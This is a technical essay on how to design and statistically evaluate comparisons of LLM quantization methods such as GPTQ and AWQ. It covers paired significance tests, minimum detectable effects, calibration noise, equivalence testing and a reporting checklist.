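A test can hardly show a loss from quantization when the unquantized model already scores close to chance. In *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models*, Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin (2026) compared 8-bit and unquantized models on five tests in Bangla. On a set of yes/no questions, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell only from 53.9% to 50.9%, and they took this as a sign that reading comprehension survives quantization. But guessing would score about 50%, so GPT-OSS had little accuracy to lose. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored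 91.4%, so the low GPT-OSS baseline probably means that the prompt didn't suit the model.

*Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) fits a formula relating accuracy to quantization settings. It leaves out models that scored within 1% of chance on a normalised scale, because the logarithms in the formula become unstable near chance.

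Scores near the maximum also hide differences between methods. On ARC-Challenge at 405B, the three quantized models in Kurtić and colleagues' version, which uses written answers, scored between 94.4 and 95.3. The four in Lee and colleagues' version, which compares probabilities, scored between 72.0 and 74.0. Those models came from different recipes, but an easier form of a test leaves fewer questions on which methods can differ.

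Formatting errors can give different scores to two methods that solve problems equally well. Suppose two quantized models each solve 80% of a set of arithmetic problems, but one leaves out the required format in 2% of its correct answers and the other in 10%. Strict matching gives them 78.4% and 72%, while a rule that accepts the last number in the output could give both 80%. Strict matching is reasonable if another program has to read the answers, but it measures formatting as well as arithmetic.

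Comparing the probabilities of candidate answers can miss failures that appear only when a model generates text. Lee and colleagues asked a 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B where the White House is. It correctly answered Washington, D.C., then repeated a passage about neighbouring buildings 11 times, and GPT-4 scored the reply 1 out of 10. A harness that only compared the probability of "Washington" with that of other cities would have marked the answer correct.

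A harness can also favour the method whose calibration texts most resemble its prompts. Neural Magic applied the chat template to GPTQ's calibration texts and used it in most of its tests. AWQ takes less information from its calibration texts, so it may benefit less from the match. Nobody appears to have tested whether this contributed to GPTQ's better results in Kurtić and colleagues' study. Running both methods with and without the template would test this.

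### Engines and kernels

The inference engine is the program that loads the model and does the arithmetic. Hossain and colleagues kept the prompts and the harness the same but ran the unquantized models in the Transformers library and the quantized ones in AutoGPTQ or llama.cpp, so their comparison changes both the engine and the quantization. Together, these changes made little difference for Llama and Qwen on most tests. But the 8-bit GPT-OSS scored about as well as random guessing on all five tests, including 18.8% on questions with five options.

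Quantizing weights to 8 bits normally reduces accuracy very little, so a drop to chance on every test suggests a fault in loading or prompting the model. The quantized file's name also includes "ShiningValiant3", which suggests that it came from a fine-tuned version rather than the baseline model. Hossain and colleagues suspect the calibration data and the architecture, but acknowledge that they can't separate the possible causes. Also running the unquantized model in llama.cpp would have shown whether the engine was at fault. Intel avoided this problem by running the 16-bit, MXFP8 and MXFP4 versions of Llama-3.1-8B in the same engine, vLLM. Their four-test averages were 72.5, 72.1 and 72.1.

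Many research papers simulate low-precision arithmetic by rounding the numbers to the low-bit grid, converting them back to 16 bits and multiplying as usual. Simulation is simple, works on any GPU and lets researchers test formats that no chip supports yet. A deployed model uses a real low-precision kernel, a routine that multiplies 8-bit numbers directly.

Integer and FP16 arithmetic can give slightly different results. For example, an integer kernel that multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products in 32 bits computes 100 × 113 + 57 × 90 as exactly 16,430. FP16 numbers of that size are 16 apart, and rounding after every step gives 16,416. The error is less than 0.1%, and real GPU routines usually keep extra precision while adding, so it should rarely matter.

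Larger differences arise when the simulation and the kernel don't quantize the same operations, as with the two attention products that SmoothQuant's released code left in floating point. Simulation also doesn't reliably measure speed or memory use. If a study takes accuracy from a simulation and speed from a real kernel, the two results may therefore be for different models.

### Scores that move between runs

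Even the same model in the same harness can score differently on a second run. Hossain and colleagues fixed the random seeds and had the harness pick the most probable option, which should in principle remove randomness, but scores on a few tests still varied by up to 0.3% on the same hardware.

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, usually because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. In FP16, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so adding 1 twice still gives 2,048, while adding 1 + 1 first gives a total of 2,050. A GPU splits long sums among many processors, and the split can depend on how many requests it handles together. These differences are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two answers with almost equal probabilities. In written answers, one changed token becomes part of the input for all the later ones, so the rest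 of the text can diverge.

Software updates cause larger shifts. An earlier version of Neural Magic's card for the 4-bit model lists an MMLU score of 69.43 for the unquantized Llama-3.1-8B, and the later version lists 68.3. The company attributes the update to Meta's modification of the chat template. But the unquantized HellaSwag score also changed, from 80.01 to 80.5, and the later card's command for that test doesn't use the template, so something else in the software probably changed.

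The same two cards show how an unquantized baseline can separate a change in the test from a change in the model. On GSM8K, the unquantized score stayed at 82.8, while the 4-bit score rose from 79.5 to 82.9. A change in the harness should have changed both scores, so Neural Magic probably rebuilt the quantized model. Without the baseline, a reader could have credited the gain to a better prompt.

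When another model does the grading, its judgments add variation to the scores. For Arena-Hard, Neural Magic had Llama-3.1-8B write one answer to each prompt and had GPT-4 judge every answer twice. The unquantized model scored 25.1 in one round and 26.5 in the other. That 1.4-point difference is almost as large as GPTQ's 1.7-point lead over AWQ on the same test.

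## Differences smaller than the test can resolve

A benchmark is only a sample of the questions someone could have asked. Even if a model answered each question identically on every run, another 500 questions of the same kind would give slightly different scores and might reverse the order of two methods with close scores. How large a gap must be to be meaningful depends on the number of questions and on how often the two models disagree.

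### Only the disagreements count

Two quantized versions of a model normally answer the same questions, so a study can compare them question by question. Suppose versions A and B each answer 500 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 330 | 30 |
| A wrong | 20 | 120 |

Suppose method A scores 72% and method B scores 70% on the same 500 questions. They are both right or both wrong on 450 of them, so the gap comes entirely from the other 50, of which A gets 30 right and B gets 20. If the methods were equally good, each of those 50 questions would be equally likely to favor A or B, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 20% of the time.

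McNemar's test makes this calculation. If b and c are the numbers of questions that only A and only B got right, the version in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The test statistic here is 81/50 = 1.62, which is below the usual significance threshold of 3.84. If the models were equally good, a value above that threshold would occur less than 5% of the time. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would make the gap even harder to detect, because its standard error would be 2.9 points instead of 1.4.

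For small counts, *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) computes the coin-toss probability exactly. If one method wins all five questions on which two methods differ, the two-sided probability is 6.3%. If it wins all six of six, the probability is 3.1%. A lead of fewer than six questions therefore cannot reach the 5% threshold, however long the test is. On HumanEval's 164 problems, with one attempt at each, six problems are 3.7 points. Pan and colleagues found differences of one and three problems between AWQ and plain rounding (RTN) on the two smaller Code Llama models.

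Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, give the counts needed for the test. They quantized two of Cloudflare's decision models, which choose one option from a fixed list, and ran 31,275 questions. Q4_K_M is a 4-bit llama.cpp format. Each comparison with the 16-bit model also changes the inference engine.

| Model and format | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy (points) | χ² |
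|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, FP8 | 193 | 129 | −0.20 | 12.3 |
| 9B, NVFP4 | 769 | 472 | −0.95 | 70.6 |
| 27B, FP8 | 241 | 208 | −0.11 | 2.3 |
| 27B, Q4_K_M | 436 | 430 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| 27B, NVFP4 | 762 | 560 | −0.65 | 30.6 |

With this many questions, a loss of 0.20 points is clearly significant. The 27B Q4_K_M model had a net loss of only six correct answers, but 866 answers changed between right and wrong.

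### The smallest gap a test can find

We can use the same reasoning to work out, before running a test, how small a difference it could find. For each question, let D be +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The average of D is the accuracy gap δ. D² is 1 when exactly one of them is right and 0 otherwise, so its average is the disagreement rate d, and the variance of D is d − δ². The standard error of the gap over m questions is therefore at most √(d/m).

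A measured gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the measured one would fall short about half the time. To find the difference in 80% of studies, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

minimum detectable effect ≤ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(d / m)

Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapted this bound from a 1968 method for matched pairs and proposed that researchers state it before testing a quantized model.

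| Disagreement rate | Detectable with 100 questions | Detectable with 500 | Questions needed for 1 point | Questions needed for 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3 points | 2.8 points | 3,920 | 43,600 |
| 10% | 8.9 points | 4.0 points | 7,840 | 87,100 |
| 20% | 12.5 points | 5.6 points | 15,680 | 174,200 |

Detecting half the gap takes four times as many questions. Even MMLU, one of the largest common tests, has only 14,042.

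The bound is a planning figure, so a smaller measured gap can still be significant. But when a test is too small, the significant gaps it finds are exaggerated. With 500 questions and 10% disagreement, a measured gap needs to be about 2.8 points to be significant. If the true gap is 1 point, every significant result in the right direction will be nearly three times the true gap or more.

The disagreement rate is the uncertain input in this calculation. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) measured it between five 16-bit chat models and their quantized versions in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. On MMLU, it was 4.3 to 9.4% for 4-bit GPTQ, 4.1 to 7.7% for 4-bit AWQ and 0.3 to 1.4% for 8-bit GPTQ. It was lower on easier tests and much higher on GSM8K, where models write out their working. A 4-bit bitsandbytes version of Llama-2-70B disagreed with the original on 18.5% of GSM8K problems. At that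 rate, the smallest difference GSM8K can resolve with its 1,319 problems is about 3.3 points.

Hard tests produce more disagreement because quantization mostly changes answers the model was unsure of. Blagojevich and Sunderland's original 9B model gave its top option a probability below 70% on 16% of questions. Those questions accounted for 86% of the answers that changed when the model was quantized to NVFP4.

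Comparing GPTQ with AWQ requires the share of questions that only one of the two models gets right, which Dutta and colleagues do not list. Their figures do set an upper limit. When only one of the two is right, exactly one of them must differ from the 16-bit model in whether it is right. The share can therefore be no higher than the sum of the rates at which each model differs from the 16-bit model, which is 8.3% on MMLU for Llama-2-70B. For planning, a range of 5 to 10% looks reasonable for multiple-choice tests at 4 bits, but too low for long written answers.

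### Published gaps against the bound

The table applies the bound to Kurtić and colleagues' comparison of GPTQ and AWQ on Llama-3.1-8B. Gaps are in points, and the last two columns assume one answer per question.

| Test | Questions | Leader and gap | Detectable at 5% disagreement | Detectable at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | GPTQ, 4.1 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | AWQ, 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
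| Winogrande | 1,267 | GPTQ, 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | GPTQ, 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | GPTQ, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| MMLU, standard | 14,042 | GPTQ, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| MMLU, with written reasoning | 14,042 | GPTQ, 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Only the last gap is well above the bound, and it would be even if the two models disagreed on 30% of the questions. It favours GPTQ on an academic test, although AWQ is slightly ahead on the academic averages.

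The HumanEval test could probably detect smaller differences than its row indicates. AWQ's score of 63.0% is impossible with one attempt at each of 164 problems, since 103 correct would give 62.8% and 104 would give 63.4%. Kurtić and colleagues also report how often at least one of ten attempts succeeded, so they probably generated at least ten programs per problem.

Repeated attempts average out luck. Suppose each model has a 50% chance of solving any problem in the same quarter of the test, and the two always get the same result on the rest. With one attempt each, they disagree on 12.5% of problems and the bound is 7.7 points. With ten attempts each, the variance falls tenfold and the bound drops to 2.4 points. But if each method reliably solves some problems that the other can't, more attempts do not remove the uncertainty about how a new set of problems would turn out. GPTQ's 4.1-point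 lead could therefore be real, but the averages are not enough to tell. A paired test of the per-problem results could settle it. Neural Magic's *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct quantized.w4a16*, the model card for the GPTQ version, links to that model's HumanEval outputs, but the test would also need AWQ's.

Averaging several tests helps less than their total size suggests. The V1 leaderboard has about 28,700 questions in six tests, but each test counts equally, so the four with roughly 800 to 1,300 questions account for most of the noise. If two versions of a model disagree on 5 to 10% of questions, the V1 average can resolve gaps of about 0.6 to 0.9 points. Lee and colleagues compared AWQ with GPTQ on nine models, and only Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.2-1B show a larger V1 gap. The "GPTQ" version of Llama-3.2-1B came from AutoRound.

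### The May 2026 pilot

Zhuang and colleagues applied their bound to OPT-2.7B, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They tested each model at 16 bits and in NF4, a 4-bit format from the bitsandbytes library, on 500 questions from each of MMLU, ARC-Easy, Winogrande and HellaSwag. All 16 differences were below 4.0 points, the smallest difference the test could detect assuming 10% disagreement. The largest was OPT's loss of 3.2 points on Winogrande, which would exceed the 2.8-point bound at 5% disagreement.

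The team had not kept the answers to individual questions, so it assumed the disagreement rate and could not run McNemar's test. The pilot illustrates how to use the bound, but it is weak evidence that 4-bit quantization is harmless. OPT and Pythia scored 24 to 27% on MMLU and ARC-Easy, about the score expected from guessing, so four of the 16 comparisons could hardly have shown a loss. NF4 is also not one of the five methods.

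The pilot also tested three prompt templates on 50 MMLU questions. Changing the template moved a model's score by 2 to 10 points, as much as or more than most quantization losses. But 10 points is five answers, and the bound for 50 questions with 10% disagreement is 12.5 points, so the pilot could not reliably detect a template effect either. The gaps of more than 20 points between laboratories' baselines are much better evidence that prompts matter.

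### Noise that more questions do not remove

The bound assumes that each model gives one fixed answer to each question, but reasoning models usually sample their answers at random. Kurtić and colleagues therefore generated 20 responses per problem for the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. They report spreads of ±4.0 to ±9.0 points on AIME 2024, where each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, and only ±0.5 to ±1.3 points on MATH-500.

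The spread is not defined, but its size is consistent with the standard deviation between single runs. If so, averaging 20 runs makes the AIME scores about 4.5 times as precise as a single run. The 4-bit version of the 8B Llama model scored 46.3, against 49.3 unquantized, a loss of about 1.4 standard errors. Only the 4-bit version of the 1.5B model lost more than two standard errors, scoring 24.6 against 30.1. A single run of each model would have revealed almost nothing about differences this small, because two runs of the same model would typically differ by several points.

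Studies also normally build one model per method, and a different calibration sample would have produced a different model. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) converted vision models to 8-bit integers. Where accuracy held up, the conversion changed 2.4 to 4.1% of decisions, and two versions calibrated on different samples of 256 inputs differed on about as many.

More questions measure one quantized model more precisely, but they don't show how the method would perform with another calibration sample. Suppose the choice of sample gives each method's scores a standard deviation of 0.3 points, which is within the range that Williams and Aletras found for GPTQ at 4 bits. Even with unlimited questions, comparing one model per method could reliably detect only gaps of about 1.2 points or more. Detecting a 0.3-point gap would take 16 models per method, each made with a different calibration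 sample. The 43,600 questions in the table are enough only to compare two particular quantized models.

This may be why some large gaps fail to repeat. In Liu and colleagues' 3-bit test of QwQ-32B, GPTQ led by 17 problems on AIME, which would be significant under McNemar's test if the two models' results differed on no more than 65 problems. But the two methods were level on QwQ's five-test average when Lotfi and colleagues repeated the comparison.

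Restarting the server is a smaller source of noise. Blagojevich and Sunderland launched each NVFP4 model twice in vLLM with identical settings, and 20 of 2,400 decisions changed on the 9B model and 22 on the 27B, compared with 139 and 136 changed by quantization to NVFP4. A third launch of the 27B model differed from the second on 4 decisions but from the first on 22, so a single repeat can badly understate the noise. In llama.cpp, restarting the unquantized models changed no decisions.

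On tests scored by a judge, grading the same answers twice, as in the Arena-Hard results, averages out some of the judge's inconsistency but none of the randomness in how the answers were generated.

### Many comparisons at once

A 5% significance threshold limits the chance of a false positive in a single comparison. If two equally good methods are compared on 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one test shows a "significant" difference is 64%. Kurtić and colleagues compared GPTQ with AWQ on 13 academic and three open-ended tests at two model sizes, which makes 32 comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, one or two of those comparisons would be significant by chance.

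The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 32 comparisons, a gap has to reach 3.16 standard errors instead of 1.96, and detecting a given difference takes about twice as many questions. Holm's method is less strict because it applies the full correction only to the smallest p-value. It applies a slightly weaker correction to each larger p-value in turn and stops at the first one that fails. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) uses Holm's method for a set of 18 tests. GPTQ's 1.3-point lead on MMLU with written reasoning would remain significant after the Bonferroni correction if the models disagreed on no more than about 25% of the questions.

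A result can remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons and still not generalize. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested llama.cpp versions of several models on 67 tool-use tasks in Polish. For an 11-billion-weight model, the 8-bit version solved 19 tasks that the 4-bit version failed, while the 4-bit version solved only one that the 8-bit version failed. That difference is significant even after correcting for 15 comparisons. But the 3-bit version did not differ significantly from the 8-bit one, with a split of 12 to 6. More compression should not repair a model, so the 4-bit result probably reflects something about that particular file, which makes it poor evidence about 4-bit quantization in general.

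McNemar's test also treats questions as independent, but MMLU groups its questions into 57 subjects, and other benchmarks ask several questions about one passage. A quantized model that loses one fact may then miss several related questions, which makes the real uncertainty larger than the formula gives.

### No difference found and shown to be equal

Many papers call a quantized model "lossless" because a test found no significant loss, but a small enough test would find none in almost any model. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) recommends an equivalence test instead. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, such as 1 point, and runs two one-sided tests (TOST), one for whether the loss is smaller than the margin and one for whether the gain is. The models count as equivalent only if both tests succeed, which happens when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies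 entirely inside the margin. With a 1-point margin, two equally accurate models need about 4,300 questions to pass 80% of the time at 5% disagreement, and 8,600 at 10%.

A loss can be statistically significant and still be small enough for two models to count as equivalent. Blagojevich and Sunderland's 27B NVFP4 model lost 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.87. The loss is significant, but the model would still count as equivalent with a 1-point margin. Their Q4_K_M version had an interval from −0.20 to +0.16, so it would be equivalent even with a 0.25-point margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a 10-point margin because its difficulty levels are that wide. That margin would be far too lenient for comparing quantization methods.

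Hu and Ramachandran call 8-bit rounding lossless because the confidence interval for the loss included zero on six of eight models. That shows only that they detected no loss on those six. They ran an equivalence test in the same paper, but on the link between changes in a model's internal circuits and its loss of accuracy. Their claim that 8-bit rounding is lossless is still plausible, because every model scored within 0.5 points of the original on 4,400 questions.

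### When small gaps add up

Many small gaps in the same direction are evidence of a real difference, even if none is significant alone, as long as the comparisons are independent. If each comparison has a true gap of 0.3 points and a standard error of 0.5, one comparison would rarely detect the gap, but 22 pooled together would detect it 80% of the time.

Published comparisons are rarely independent, however. In Kurtić and colleagues' 70B results, AWQ beats GPTQ on 11 of 13 academic tests. By a sign test, fair coins would land at least this unevenly about 2% of the time. Two of the 13 tests use the same MMLU questions, and counting them once raises the probability to 4%. These results are reasonable evidence that their AWQ file was slightly better than their GPTQ file on academic tests. They are weaker evidence about the methods, because AWQ led on only six of the 13 tests on the 8B model.

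Lee and colleagues' results weaken more when counted this way. AWQ wins 14 comparisons to GPTQ's two, for which the sign test gives a probability of 0.4%. But each model appears on both leaderboards, and three of the "GPTQ" models came from AutoRound. Excluding those three leaves six models. AWQ leads on both leaderboards for four of them, and the other two have mixed results. For four wins out of four, the sign test gives 12.5%.

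Zhuang and colleagues found losses in all eight of their comparisons on the two 7B models. A one-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.4%, but they warn that this overstates the evidence because the four tests of each model share the same weights. The losses also vary less than expected. If the quantized and original models disagreed on 5% of questions, as the team assumed, about 25 of 500 answers would change in each test, and the net loss would typically vary by five questions from test to test. All eight losses were between two and four questions. Either NF4 changed far fewer answers than the team assumed, or something else made the results unusually uniform. The first explanation is doubtful because Dutta and colleagues found that another 4-bit bitsandbytes version of Llama-2-7B disagreed with its original on 4.6 to 10.7% of questions.

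Small gaps are more convincing when they recur across separately quantized models. AWQ's 4-bit perplexity leads in its own paper were tiny, but it led on all seven models, which would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time. SpQR's leads over GPTQ in its own paper were much larger, and it won on most or all of the texts for each of the six models, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. This consistency is good evidence that one recipe beat another in each paper, but a better GPTQ recipe might have changed all of those results in the same way.

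## How to run a comparison that others can reproduce

Whether others can reproduce a comparison depends mostly on what the team does before scoring any model. A significance test can show that one recipe beat another, but not that the team chose the losing recipe badly.

### Choosing the question

A team first decides whether to compare algorithms, formats or default software. To compare algorithms such as GPTQ and AWQ, it quantizes the same layers with the same grid and group size, so that the algorithms differ only in how they choose the quantized weights. To compare formats such as FP8 and INT8, it uses the best available recipe for each, because a weak recipe would make the format look bad. To find out what most users will get, it runs each program with its default settings and reports the version of each.

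A study has probably skipped this step if it draws a conclusion about an algorithm from two models that also differ in format.

### Equal size and equal effort

A comparison should test quantization algorithms at the same effective bits per weight, which is safest to measure from the finished file. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), a study of small models running as agents, calculates it from each file's byte count and number of weights, because some llama.cpp formats use more bits than their names suggest. If two files differ by more than about one percent in effective bits per weight, the comparison should be rechecked.

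Group size should be checked separately. *JARQ* (2026) changed only the group size in 3- and 4-bit versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B. Groups of 64 gave 0.57 to 3.95% lower perplexity than groups of 128, enough to reverse a close ranking. Methods can also use different numbers of levels. In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026), RTN rounds to the integers from −7 to 7 and GPTQ to those from −8 to 7. This matters little when the paper compares each method with an improved version of itself, but it would give GPTQ a small advantage in a direct comparison with RTN.

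Every method should get the same tuning budget, counted in settings tried or GPU-hours, on development tasks that are not in the final test. Kurtić and colleagues tuned on one leaderboard and checked on the other. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QDA*, went further. They used an AI agent to search for good recipes, gave it 64 GPU-hours per search and no access to the test benchmarks, and scanned every file the agent could read for test questions. On one model, the agent beat two standard search algorithms that had the same budget and library of methods, by 0.2 to 1.2 points in two formats and by about 0.1 in the third.

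Those comparisons are fair, but the ones behind the paper's main results are less so. The GPTQ and AWQ baselines use LLM Compressor's default settings, so the agent beats them partly through tuning and partly through a better choice of methods. *Softmax Reparameterization* acknowledges the same problem and does not credit its gains to the new method alone, because its larger search also had a larger validation budget.

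Tuning has probably gone wrong if a method wins on the development tasks and loses on the test tasks, or if its best setting lies at the edge of the range the team tried.

### Several calibration samples

A team should build each recipe several times, with a different sample of calibration texts each time, because the choice of texts affects the score. Li, Zhao and colleagues scored models by KL divergence, which measures how far a model's predictions have moved from the unquantized model's. Scoring the same model twice gave exactly the same value, but rebuilding it on another random subset of the calibration texts changed the value by 0.5 to 1.6%. They treated smaller differences as ties.

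*G²PTQ* (2026) reports results over three random seeds. Its new method averaged 75.40 ± 0.40 on four reasoning tests and GPTQ averaged 75.17 ± 0.11, so the lead is smaller than the new method's spread. The caption doesn't specify whether the seeds changed the calibration texts, the sampled answers or both, which readers need to know to interpret the ±.

The report should also give the amount of calibration text. *Component Type, Not Reconstruction Error, Predicts Attention Quantization Sensitivity* (2026) calibrated GPTQ on 2,048 tokens, 1/128 of the amount in the original recipe. The paper states this, so readers can allow for it.

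If the ranking of two methods keeps changing from one calibration sample to the next, the result is a tie, even if one method has a slightly higher average.

### One setup for the baseline and the quantized models

The team should score the unquantized baseline with the same harness, engine and prompts as the quantized models. A gap of several points between the baseline's score and its published scores suggests a difference in prompts or scoring. If nearly every quantized model beats the baseline, the baseline probably ran in a different setup. Running the baseline twice shows how much scores vary when nothing has changed.

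Kurt's study is a good example of fixing versions. It names the llama.cpp build (b7600), the lm-eval harness release (0.4.9.2) and the version numbers of four of its five test tasks. It uses Llama's default chat template throughout, and Kurt published all the quantized models. Zhuang and colleagues recommend trying at least three prompt templates on every benchmark, which would show whether the ranking of methods depends on the wording.

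### Keeping every answer

The study should save each model's answer to each question, because a paired test needs them. The test results take little space to publish. *LoopQ* (2026), which tests quantized robot-control models, lists the number of tasks for each of four models, the gap between each method and RTN on identical tasks, and an exact McNemar p-value. Seven of the eight gaps are 0.7 points or less, with p-values of 0.11 or more. In the eighth, AWQ scores 2.4 points below RTN on UniVLA, with p below 0.001, which would remain significant after correcting for eight comparisons.

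A fixed tie threshold is a poor substitute for a paired test. *Recurrent Residual Quantization* (2026) averages scores over five multiple-choice tests and counts differences within 0.1 points as ties, which it describes as common practice. If two models disagree on 5% of the questions, those tests can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.65 points or more. The paper also takes its GPTQ scores from an earlier paper, so a paired test is impossible unless the earlier team published the model's answer to each question.

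The analysis is more convincing if the team writes it down first. Zhuang and colleagues propose a five-line form for this:

1. The number of questions behind the claim.
2. The significance level and the desired chance of finding a real difference.
3. The expected disagreement rate, with a reason.
4. The minimum detectable effect that follows.
5. A promise to keep the answers, and to recalculate the effect if the models disagree more often than expected.

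Suppose a team plans for 10% disagreement on MMLU's 14,042 questions and finds 1,500 disagreements. The upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate is then about 11%, which raises the minimum detectable effect from 0.75 to 0.79 percentage points.

Planning also prevents selective reporting. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, one of four precision levels had only two tasks with different outcomes, too few for a test. The paper still counted that level in its correction for multiple comparisons, because dropping it would have made the other results look stronger.

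### A worked design: GPTQ against AWQ

The following design compares the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 4-bit weights, using three recipes for each method. The model is from 2024, but several laboratories have published scores for the unquantized version, so the baseline is easy to check.

| Recipe | Settings | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Default | One named release of LLM Compressor, nothing changed | What will most users get? |
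| Matched | Same symmetric grid, groups of 128, clipping rule and texts for both methods | Which algorithm rounds better? |
| Tuned | The best of 12 settings per method, at the matched size | How good can each method get? |

Both methods use the same five calibration samples, so 2 methods × 3 recipes × 5 samples gives 30 models. A sixth sample is for tuning only. Tuning compares 12 settings per method on ARC-Challenge, Winogrande and MATH-500, which together have 2,939 questions. If two settings disagree on 10% of the questions, that is enough to detect a gap of about 1.6 points, so tuning will eliminate bad settings but can't choose reliably among good ones. KL divergence on the same prompts might separate them better. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that it ranked 82% of 44 model pairs in the same order as a full accuracy test, compared with 73% for the layer error that GPTQ and AWQ minimize.

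The team chooses two outcome measures before running the final test. One is accuracy on MMLU, where the harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. The other is the share of written answers that are correct on GSM8K (1,319 problems), IFEval (541), MBPP (500) and HumanEval (164).

The uncertainty comes from the questions and from the calibration samples. If d is the disagreement rate, m the number of questions, σ the standard deviation between calibration samples and n the number of samples per method, then

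standard error of the gap ≈ √(d/m + 2σ²/n)

For MMLU, with d = 10%, σ = 0.3 points and n = 5, the two parts of the standard error are 0.27 and 0.19 points, which combine to 0.33. Multiplying by 2.8, as in the earlier bound, gives 0.92 points. Because the design includes six comparisons (three recipes on two outcomes), the Bonferroni correction raises the multiplier to 3.48.

| | MMLU | Written answers |
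|---|---|---|
| Questions | 14,042 | 2,524 |
| Assumed disagreement | 10% | 20% |
| Detectable gap, questions only | 0.75 points | 2.5 points |
| With calibration noise | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| With correction for six comparisons | 1.1 | 3.2 |

These figures are slightly high because the formula counts some of the calibration noise twice. But σ is a guess based on averages over ten tasks, and a single test could vary more. If σ were 1 point on MMLU, the detectable gap in the last row would rise from 1.1 to 2.4 points, and only more calibration samples would reduce it much.

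The design could therefore confirm an MMLU lead of 1.3 points, which GPTQ had with written reasoning in Kurtić and colleagues' tests, but not a lead of 0.5. If GPTQ's true lead on the written answers were 2.9 points, its average lead on their open-ended tasks at 8B, the design would detect it about 70% of the time. A team mainly interested in code would need more problems or several attempts at each.

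Speeds published by Kurtić and colleagues give a rough estimate of the cost. On one A6000 GPU, their 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B handled 4.1 requests per second with 1,024 input tokens and 128 output tokens, and 1.3 per second with 1,024 of each. At those rates, MMLU takes about 57 minutes per model and the written tests about 32. The 30 models and two baseline runs take about 48 GPU-hours, and testing the 24 candidate settings adds about 7. Building all 54 models adds 27, assuming half an hour each. The total is about 80 GPU-hours, or $65 at the 2024 rental price of $0.80 an hour.

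Evaluating a reasoning model takes far more compute. Li, Zhao and colleagues generated about ten thousand long answers for each quantized model, which took 23 GPU-hours for an 8B distilled model and 60 to 86 for newer Qwen models. At those rates, evaluating 30 models would take between 690 and 2,580 GPU-hours before any tuning.

### A reporting template

The first two columns below list what a comparison should report. Readers can also use the list to audit a paper, as the third column shows for the GPTQ and AWQ comparison by Kurtić and colleagues, one of the better documented.

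| Item | What to report | Kurtić and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Algorithm, format or default software | Algorithm, to choose a 4-bit method |
| Models | Exact names | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 70B-Instruct |
| Format | Bits, group size, grid, layers left in 16 bits | W4A16-INT, groups of 128 for both; grid and excluded layers not stated |
| Size | Effective bits per weight, from the file | Not stated |
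| Recipe | Every setting of every method | GPTQ with squared-error clipping, but no damping or column order; only the group size for AWQ |
| Tuning | Development tasks, settings tried per method | Tuned on V1, checked on V2; number of settings not stated |
| Calibration | Source, number, length and format of texts; seeds | OpenPlatypus for GPTQ; the rest not stated |
| Baseline | Scores from the same setup | BF16 scores beside each comparison, though MMLU at 70B has two values |
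| Prompts | Template, worked examples, scoring rule | Meta's prompts for V1; worked examples listed for both leaderboards |
| Software | Versions of quantizer, engine and harness | vLLM 0.6.4.post1 for the speed tests; no version for the accuracy harness |
| Answers | Output for every question | Not in the paper; a model card links the 8B GPTQ model's HumanEval outputs |
| Noise | Repeats, paired tests, intervals, minimum detectable effect | Two rounds of judging on Arena-Hard, with intervals for GPTQ but not AWQ; no paired tests |

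The study covers four of the twelve items well, seven in part, and one (size) not at all. The lack of detail in the AWQ recipe matters most, because nobody could rebuild the losing model from the paper. In general, omitting either the size or the recipe is enough to leave a close ranking uncertain. Missing software versions matter less when the baseline comes from the same setup.

*Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents* (2026) shows how complete the recipe line can be. For its 4-bit GPTQ models, it reports 1% damping, asymmetric groups of 128, activation order and true-sequential calibration. It also reports that the calibration data are 57 agent transcripts from 39 retail and 18 airline tasks, that none of these tasks is among the 85 development tasks, and which seed was used for the draw. The paper calls its version of AWQ "AWQ-style" because it leaves out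 the clipping search, so readers know not to take the score as AWQ's.

### What shared toolkits settle

Toolkits that implement many methods remove some of these differences. LLMC, by Gong and colleagues, covers 16 methods and calibrates nearly all of them on the same texts, preprocessed the same way and cut to 512 tokens (a quarter of GPTQ's original length). It can also export a model to several inference engines, including vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and llama.cpp.

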